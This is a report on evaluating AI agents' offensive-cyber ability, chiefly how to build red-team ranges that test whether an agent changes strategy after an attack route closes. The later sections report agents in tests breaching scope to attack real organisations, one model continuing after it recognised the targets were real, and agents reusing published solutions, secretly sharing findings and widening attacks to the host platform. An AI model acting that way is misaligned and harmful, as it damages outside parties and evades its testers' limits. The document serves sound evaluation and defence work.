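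GPT-6 Cyber, a version of the model that OpenAI offers to vetted security researchers, gives an idea of how many separate weaknesses a single target can have. NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber With 'Critical' Cybersecurity Rating* reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-6 Cyber helped develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the core of the Linux operating system, 588 of them previously unknown. Fixing one would leave the others exploitable. The exploits aren't necessarily 948 separate strategies, because attacks on the core of an operating system usually require the attacker to be running a program on the machine already, and a defender who prevents that could stop many of them at once. The figures also come from OpenAI itself, and they don't show how much of the work people did.

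The same difficulty affects the safeguards that developers put on models. OpenAI's outside testing judged how serious a jailbreak (a way of getting a model past its refusals) was by checking how well the jailbroken model still did on ExploitBench. None of the four testing companies found a jailbreak that met the criteria. OpenAI also tried previously reported jailbreaks on the same benchmark, and none produced a qualifying exploit.

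These results are encouraging, but they cover only one technique, writing exploits. They provide little evidence about intrusions that rely on a reused password and an overprivileged account, where each request might look like routine administration. OpenAI recognises in its threat model that a user can combine permissible steps across sessions and accounts into something harmful, and it has other defences, including account monitoring. An exploit benchmark can't measure how well those defences would work against a user who switches to another kind of attack.

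### Should flexibility count separately?

The best reason to count the ability to pursue several strategies is that real defenders close attack routes. In Infosecurity Magazine, Peter Haigh of the NCSC advises organisations to deal with vulnerabilities within hours, not days, and to be able to isolate compromised systems while keeping critical services running. GPT-6.2 Astra's attacks on Zero Energy took a median of 15 hours, and defenders could easily close a route in that time.

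Models' difficulty with changing plans has also been part of the safety margin. In late 2025, Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* reported that leading models often produced correct commands but struggled to work out what to do when a path was blocked. It named this as one of the obstacles to fully autonomous intrusions and warned against assuming that it would last. A developer relying on that weakness would want to know when it disappeared, but would not have learned this from scores on single-route tasks. In December 2025, Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* reported that OpenAI's models had gone from 27% to 76% on a capture-the-flag test between August and November. OpenAI has since retired its internal capture-the-flag test because newer models do too well on it.

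One objection to measuring flexibility separately is that success on varied targets already measures it. A network with one route closed is a different network with fewer weaknesses. If a model succeeds on enough different networks, some of them will resemble the one with the closed route, and a separate measure would count the same ability twice.

This objection holds for an agent that arrives after the repair, but less well for one that is halfway through an attack when its route closes. That agent has already spent part of its budget, may have raised an alarm, and has to notice that its plan no longer works. The 2025 agents on GOAD had many other leads and still kept returning to the same task. The objection also depends on having a test set of many networks whose easy routes are already closed, and Zero Energy is the only published network of that kind that any model has solved.

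Another objection is that an attacker needs only one route, but how strong this objection is depends on the harm. OpenAI's disaster scenarios include an exploit that spreads by itself through widely used software, disruption of industrial or other critical infrastructure, and a major intrusion into international financial systems. A self-spreading exploit needs only one flaw and could do most of its damage before anyone repaired it. An intrusion into a bank's systems has to last longer while defenders try to end it, so a second strategy is worth more there.

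People can also supply the flexibility that a model lacks. According to Irregular, an AI system did much of the work in the GTG-1002 hacking campaign, while human operators chose the targets, checked the results and made the key decisions. A rigid model can be dangerous if the person using it knows when to give up on a plan. This is a serious objection for misuse by skilled groups, but it doesn't apply to novices or to a model acting by itself.

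Finally, cheap repetition may do as much harm as planning. Axios reported that OpenAI linked longer autonomous operation to brute-force attacks. A rigid agent that succeeded in 10% of runs at $17 each would cost an average of $170 per success, about the same as GPT-6.2 Astra's median of $168 on Zero Energy. If nobody notices failures, the two are equally dangerous to anyone whose network they can both enter. But the rigid agent fails an average of nine times for every success, so against a defender who notices half of all failures, it has an 18% chance of succeeding before it is noticed, as the table shows. Repetition also doesn't help if the rigid agent's only route is closed.

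These objections are good reasons not to make flexibility a requirement for reaching a threshold. A model with a single route into every hospital in a country is dangerous enough that it should not be cleared for lacking a second. But developers should still consider flexibility when deciding that a model is below a threshold or that a particular fix has made it safe, because both decisions depend on what the model would do if its usual route were closed.

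Critical is also the highest level in OpenAI's framework. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes the company's finding that both models meet the Critical threshold, as GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Cyber already had. The level therefore no longer distinguishes these models, and a defender deciding what to repair first would learn more from how each model behaves after an attack route closes.

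## How should a red-team test be built to measure strategic flexibility?

A red team attacks a system with its owner's permission to find out how well it would withstand a real intruder. To test whether an attacking AI agent can change strategy, testers need a target with at least two complete routes to the goal, and they must be able to close one without affecting the other.

Few designers have built targets this way. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) describes how the AI Security Institute moved from adapting public capture-the-flag tasks to building its own networks, with varied operating systems, realistic layouts and defensive tools. This makes a range more like a company's network. But if the weaknesses still form a single chain, an agent that is blocked at one step may have no other route to try.

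### Building the target

Suppose the designers plant three routes, X, Y and Z, which lead from the same starting point to the same objective and have no weakness in common. If they can repair each route separately, they have eight versions of the network:

| Number of versions | Planted routes left open | What agents' runs on them show |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | all three | which routes the agent prefers |
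| 3 | two | whether it finds another route when one is closed |
| 3 | one | whether it can complete that route at all |
| 1 | none | whether the designers missed a route |

A script can do much of the checking. When it runs the known solution to X, it should succeed on the four versions where X is open and fail on the other four. If repairing X also breaks Y, the two routes share something, perhaps a server.

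The designers need experienced human testers to look for routes that nobody planned, because a script can't find them. These testers should have had no part in building the network, and they should try to break into the version with every planted route closed. Reviewing the design isn't enough, as the router error in Zero Energy shows. Models can help with the search. When the AI Security Institute used several models to look for weaknesses in its own research platform, one found the five-step chain to other users' data for less than £150 in tokens, and the whole project cost less than £1,000. The institute's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed the chain.

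Human testers can also measure how hard each route is. Each tester should attempt only one of the single-route versions, because someone who has already broken in by X knows the network when starting on Y. If people need four hours for X and forty for Y, an agent that fails after X is repaired may simply be unable to carry out Y. Human times are only a rough guide to how hard a route is for a model, so the agent should also attempt the single-route versions.

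Designers can close a route by removing the vulnerable website or by leaving it running with the flaw repaired. Only the second method tests whether the agent will abandon a failed attack, because the agent has a reason to try the website and must discover that the attack no longer works. Using both methods helps distinguish an agent that can't carry out the remaining route from one that doesn't switch to it in time. For example, if an agent completes route Y in 8 of 10 runs when the other routes are absent and only 3 of 10 when they are present and repaired, it can carry out Y but probably spends too long on the others first.

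### Scoring the objective

A run should count as a success if the agent reaches the objective by any route within the rules. The proof that it reached the objective can be a hidden string that changes before every run, so that an old answer won't work. The designers can also have the network log each use of a planted weakness, so they can identify most routes without relying on the agent's account of what it did.

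Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) describes the consultancy's tests on a corporate network, which scored models by checking their progress against network traffic, security logs and intrusion sensors. The intrusion score awards points for progress through seven stages, from reconnaissance to control of the domain, but a model that gets further can still score lower. GLM-5.2 took control of the domain and scored 47, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 53 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 50 without getting that far.

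The likely reason is that the score combines tests with and without a stolen login, so steady partial progress can outweigh an occasional complete attack. Partial progress is worth reporting in a separate column, especially when every run fails.

### What to record and publish

For each run, a useful record would contain:

- the route that reached the objective, if any, and the weaknesses it used
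- every route the agent tried and abandoned, and how far it got
- every change of plan and what came just before it, such as a refusal by the target, an error in the agent's own command, a defender's action or a prompt from the harness
- the tokens, time and money used, and the limits on each
- the model, its reasoning setting, the harness, the prompt and the tools
- any human help, and any refusal by the model to carry out the task

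The publication should also give the number of runs that the testers started, finished and discarded, with reasons. Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) show why in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*. They ran Claude Opus 4.5 ten times as a single agent on one practice network and reported its best result, 8 of 27 hidden strings. Eight of the ten runs had stopped at one string or none because of connection failures and other technical faults. In another test, a team of Claude Opus 4.6 agents reached 19 strings, but the researchers invalidated the run because the agents had looked up published solutions. They could verify only 14 strings as legitimate. During long sessions, agents sometimes stopped to wait for instructions, and a person told them to continue.

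Refusals need their own label because they aren't failures to find a route. In Booz Allen's tests, OpenAI's general model refused a task that required stealth, but the cyber version accepted it.

### Labelling strategies

Logs can show which planted weaknesses an agent used, but people have to judge whether an unplanned route counts as a new strategy and why the agent abandoned an old one. Two people should label each run separately, without knowing which model produced it, because someone who expects the newest model to be inventive may mistake a new command for a new strategy. Even with the model's name removed, its writing style may identify it, so the labellers can read the commands and the target's responses before the agent's explanations.

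They also need the rules in advance, including the list of planted weaknesses and the criteria for what counts as a distinct strategy. The AI Security Institute has released a tool called Transect that helps evaluators follow an agent's work and check their interpretation against the transcript.

The share of runs on which the labellers agree can flatter them. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for the agreement they would reach by chance:

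κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Suppose two people sort 50 runs into those that changed strategy and those that didn't, and agree on 46, or 92%. If each put 25 runs in each group, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.84. If each found only five runs that changed strategy, chance agreement is 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% and kappa is 0.56, because they agree on only three of those five. Since changes of strategy may well be rare, testers should publish each person's labels as well as the final ones.

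### Adding a defender

A test that closes an attack route before the run starts is easier than a defended network, where an attacker may lose a route while using it. The AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* notes that the institute's ranges had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts.

CISA's August 2026 advisory, *A Tale of Two SOCs*, gives a human comparison. (A SOC, or security operations centre, is the team that watches a network for attacks.) WaterISAC's *CISA's Red Team Advisory Puts a Water Utility Under the Microscope* (2026) reports that CISA attacked two organisations at the same time with nearly identical methods. At one of them, a water utility, three employees clicked on malicious links. eWEEK's *CISA Red Team Tests Expose Cloud and Identity Gaps in Critical Infrastructure* (2026) reports that the defenders isolated their computers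 after about 10, 2 and 20 minutes, which cut off the attackers' access.

The utility's staff then ran the red team's software on a chosen computer so the exercise could continue from inside. The team recovered an unprotected password for a service account with excessive permissions, then gained control of the whole domain. The defenders caught and quarantined some of this later activity, according to GRC Report.

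The defenders had closed the team's way in, but weaknesses further inside were still open. The utility gave the team a second way in, so the team didn't find one itself. If a tester lets an AI agent back in like this, the tester should record it as a restart with help, not a change of strategy.

At the other organisation, a government services body, the attackers didn't need to restart. Paganini (2026), in *CISA Red Team Fully Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs*, writes that the organisation's defenders never detected the breach, but eWEEK reports that their tools raised alerts and the response was ineffective. A test should therefore record separately whether a tool raised an alert and whether anybody acted on it.

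Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues put AI defenders on several networks and used Claude Opus 4.6 as the attacker. In the smallest network, two web servers with the same software flaw led to four databases. Without a defender, the attacker captured all six hidden strings. When a defender protected one web server, the attacker went in through the other and captured four. This change of plan was useful, but it relied on the same flaw, so updating both servers would have closed both entrances.

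When the defence covered every machine, the attacker captured nothing in the hour allowed. The same happened on a network of 30 machines, but there the defenders had made every server unreachable. A company usually can't do that, because its customers need to reach its website. Testers need to check that ordinary users can still do their work. Otherwise, a defender can win by switching everything off, and the test doesn't measure the attacker's flexibility.

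On a simulated company network, the attack took 12 hours with a defender and 4 without. The defender changed all the domain passwords but left a default login on the monitoring system. The attacker used that login to find a new administrator password in the monitoring records. The password change was a real obstacle and the attacker overcame it, but the undefended attack had also used default logins on the monitoring tools. Changing those logins might have stopped both attacks, so the two attacks don't establish two distinct strategies.

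The attacker compromised 6 machines when it faced a defender, compared with 11 in the better of two undefended sessions. The other undefended session also reached 6, after some workstations crashed, so the defender's effect on the count is uncertain.

The defender won more clearly on a military range that simulated a healthcare provider and a government agency. It blocked the attacker's address after 48 minutes, and the attacker spent about six more hours trying to get around the block without taking over any machines. Without a defender, the complete takeover had taken about 48 hours over several sessions, and one session of about four hours had yielded only three machines. A fair comparison would give both attackers the same amount of time.

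None of these experiments shows an attacker completing an independent second strategy after a defender blocked the first. They also had few sessions per condition. Some authors work for Alias Robotics or for the company that supplied two of the ranges, and Alias Robotics' *The Unfair Advantage in Cyber Defense* uses the results to promote that company's products.

An AI defender's choices also vary between runs, which adds a second source of randomness. A scripted defender would be better for comparing attackers. When it detected that an agent had used a planted weakness, it would wait ten minutes, then repair the weakness and remove any access the agent had gained through it. Every agent would then lose its route in the same way, partway through an attack. Once testers know how agents respond, they can add AI or human defenders to see whether agents can still change strategy against an opponent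 who adapts.

### Changing the harness

How flexible a model looks may depend on its harness. RAND, an American research organisation, found that people with chatbots from August 2025 almost never solved its harder capture-the-flag challenges, even with eight hours. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, a ready-made harness, running Claude Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.6. The agents solved every challenge in under an hour each, for less than $20 in total. The prompts contained no meaningful cyber knowledge, and people stepped in only to deal with stalled processes.

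The researchers conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code now has these capabilities. That is plausible, but they ran the agents themselves rather than giving them to novices. They also changed the model and the harness together, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed.

*Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (IT Brief New Zealand, 2026) reports on a contest run by the training company Hack The Box, in which 120 of 1,078 teams used AI agents. The agents helped experienced teams but were associated with worse results among less skilled ones. Perhaps novices do better when they leave the agent alone than when they direct it. That possibility is another reason to record every human intervention.

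Booz Allen's tests come closer to isolating the harness's effect. It first tested 18 models without a harness in the usual sense. Each model issued commands one at a time, with no tool menu or extra software to organise its work. Claude Sonnet 5 came fifteenth with 13 points, compared with 80 for Claude Mythos. Booz Allen then reports that Claude Sonnet with an attack harness "rivaled" Mythos, but it gives no score for that combination and doesn't specify which version of Sonnet it used.

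Booz Allen sells cyber services, and its recommendations favour the kind of work it does. It also claims that its deception methods reduced AI attackers' success by more than 95%. Its harness result needs independent confirmation, but it is consistent with the gains that Deng and colleagues saw when they added planning tools.

To separate the model's effect from the harness's, testers could run each of two models in the same two harnesses. One harness would only pass along commands and results, while the other would keep a plan and tell the model when to reconsider. If a model changes strategy only in the second harness, the combination is flexible, but the model hasn't shown that it can switch unprompted. A defender should worry about the best combination, since an attacker can choose the harness.

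### Keeping runs independent

A tester learns little from repeated runs if one agent can learn from another. Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of finding route Y by itself. If the agent in the third of twelve runs finds Y and leaves instructions that every later agent follows, ten of the twelve runs succeed. The tester would estimate a success rate of 83%, even though the agents discovered Y only once.

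During tests, agents have reused other agents' work and exchanged findings. Sperisen and colleagues saw one model save time and money by building on what a different model had left on the target. Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026) reports that in one of the AI Security Institute's evaluations, later agents found and reused accounts and other material that an earlier agent had left for them. IBM's *AI hacking tests exposed an enterprise security problem* reports that OpenAI's models built a forum to exchange findings during a test, then built another after researchers removed the first.

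The remedy is to restore the whole network from a clean copy before every run, replace its passwords and hidden strings, and clear the agent's memory. Agents in separate runs must have no way to reach each other. Testers may still want to study cooperating agents, because attackers can use them. In that case, the whole group counts as one run, even if it contains a thousand agents.

### Limits on what the agent may attack

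An agent that is free to choose how it reaches its goal may take actions the testers never intended. In 2026, agents in evaluations by the AI Security Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems outside the tests. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs and found three incidents in which a model gained unauthorised access to a real organisation. Such incidents were rare, but they affected organisations that had not agreed to take part.

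Testers can't rely on agents to notice the boundary. According to Help Net Security, one Claude model in those incidents recognised that its targets were real and kept attacking. Another also recognised this, but then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation. Only the newest model stopped after concluding that its target was real, and Anthropic thought that even this model had gone too far.

Closing routes probably raises the risk that an agent attacks systems outside the test. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues found that blocked attackers widened their attacks to the platform hosting the range and the defender's machine, so the researchers had to add explicit limits to the prompt. The version with every planted route closed needs particular care, because an agent that keeps trying may have nothing legitimate left to attack. The agent should be able to end the run by reporting that it found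 no route, and should score no lower for this than an agent that fails in any other way.

Written limits can't replace technical ones. TechRadar's *When AI finds the path you didn't know existed*, by an employee of a security company, argues that instructions can't make up for weak infrastructure. Testers should therefore:

- keep the network physically or technically separate from the internet and from their own systems, and check the separation before each series of runs
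- put no real passwords, personal data or working accounts inside it
- tell the agent exactly which machines and actions are allowed, and when it must stop
- watch the run from outside the agent's reach, with an automatic stop and a person on duty who can end it

Mathur reports that the institute ran Zero Energy without internet access. This keeps agents from looking up published solutions but removes information that a real attacker would have.

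If the model acts outside the limits, testers should end the run and record the action as a breach of scope. The action may show ingenuity, but it doesn't count as a second strategy for the assigned objective. Writing down the limits in advance makes testers less likely to argue afterwards about whether an unexpected route was clever or a cheat.

### What it would cost

Running one model 59 times in one harness would cost $9,912 in model use, based on GPT-6.2 Astra's median of $168 per success on Zero Energy. Help Net Security reports a median of 15.4 hours and 73.1 million tokens, so 59 runs would also take about 909 hours of running time and 4.3 billion tokens. The actual cost could be higher, because a few very long runs raise the total without changing the median, and failed runs may continue until they reach their limit.

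Even if all 59 runs took the same route, they would show only the agent's preference, not what it would do if the route closed. Fewer runs can answer that:

| Design | Runs | Model cost | Running time | What no sign of another route would mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave all routes open | 59 | $9,912 | 909 hours | the agent chooses another route in at most 5% of runs |
| 12 runs with all open, 12 with the favourite closed | 24 | $4,032 | 370 hours | after the closure, it succeeds in at most 22% of runs |
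| The same, then 12 more with the next favourite also closed | 36 | $6,048 | 554 hours | each closure has its own limit of 22% |

The 24-run design is the better use of money because, although its limit is looser, it applies to the ability the test is meant to measure. The 36-run design is worth the extra $2,016 only if the agent succeeds after the first closure, so testers can wait for that result before deciding. The institute's optstop tool similarly continues tests where the results are uncertain and stops where they are precise or stable enough. Testers should fix the stopping rule beforehand, because otherwise they may be tempted to stop when they like the result.

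Running the models may cost less than the human work. The institute estimates that a human would need 20 hours on The Last Ones. If five people test each of three routes and each attempt takes that long, the testing requires 300 hours of expert work, or $30,000 at an assumed $100 an hour. Building the network and labelling the runs would cost extra. An AI defender adds little by comparison. In Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues' hour-long sessions, a single Claude Opus 4.6 defender with control of every machine cost less than $3, although giving each of 30 machines its own defender cost $63.

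The network and the human testing can be reused for many models, so their cost per model falls with use, but each new combination of model and harness adds to the cost of running the models. Testing two models in two harnesses would cost $39,648 at 59 runs per combination and $16,128 at 24, assuming every run costs as much as one with GPT-6.2 Astra. The smaller design would cost less than half as much and would show whether each combination can recover from a closed route and whether recovery depends on the harness.
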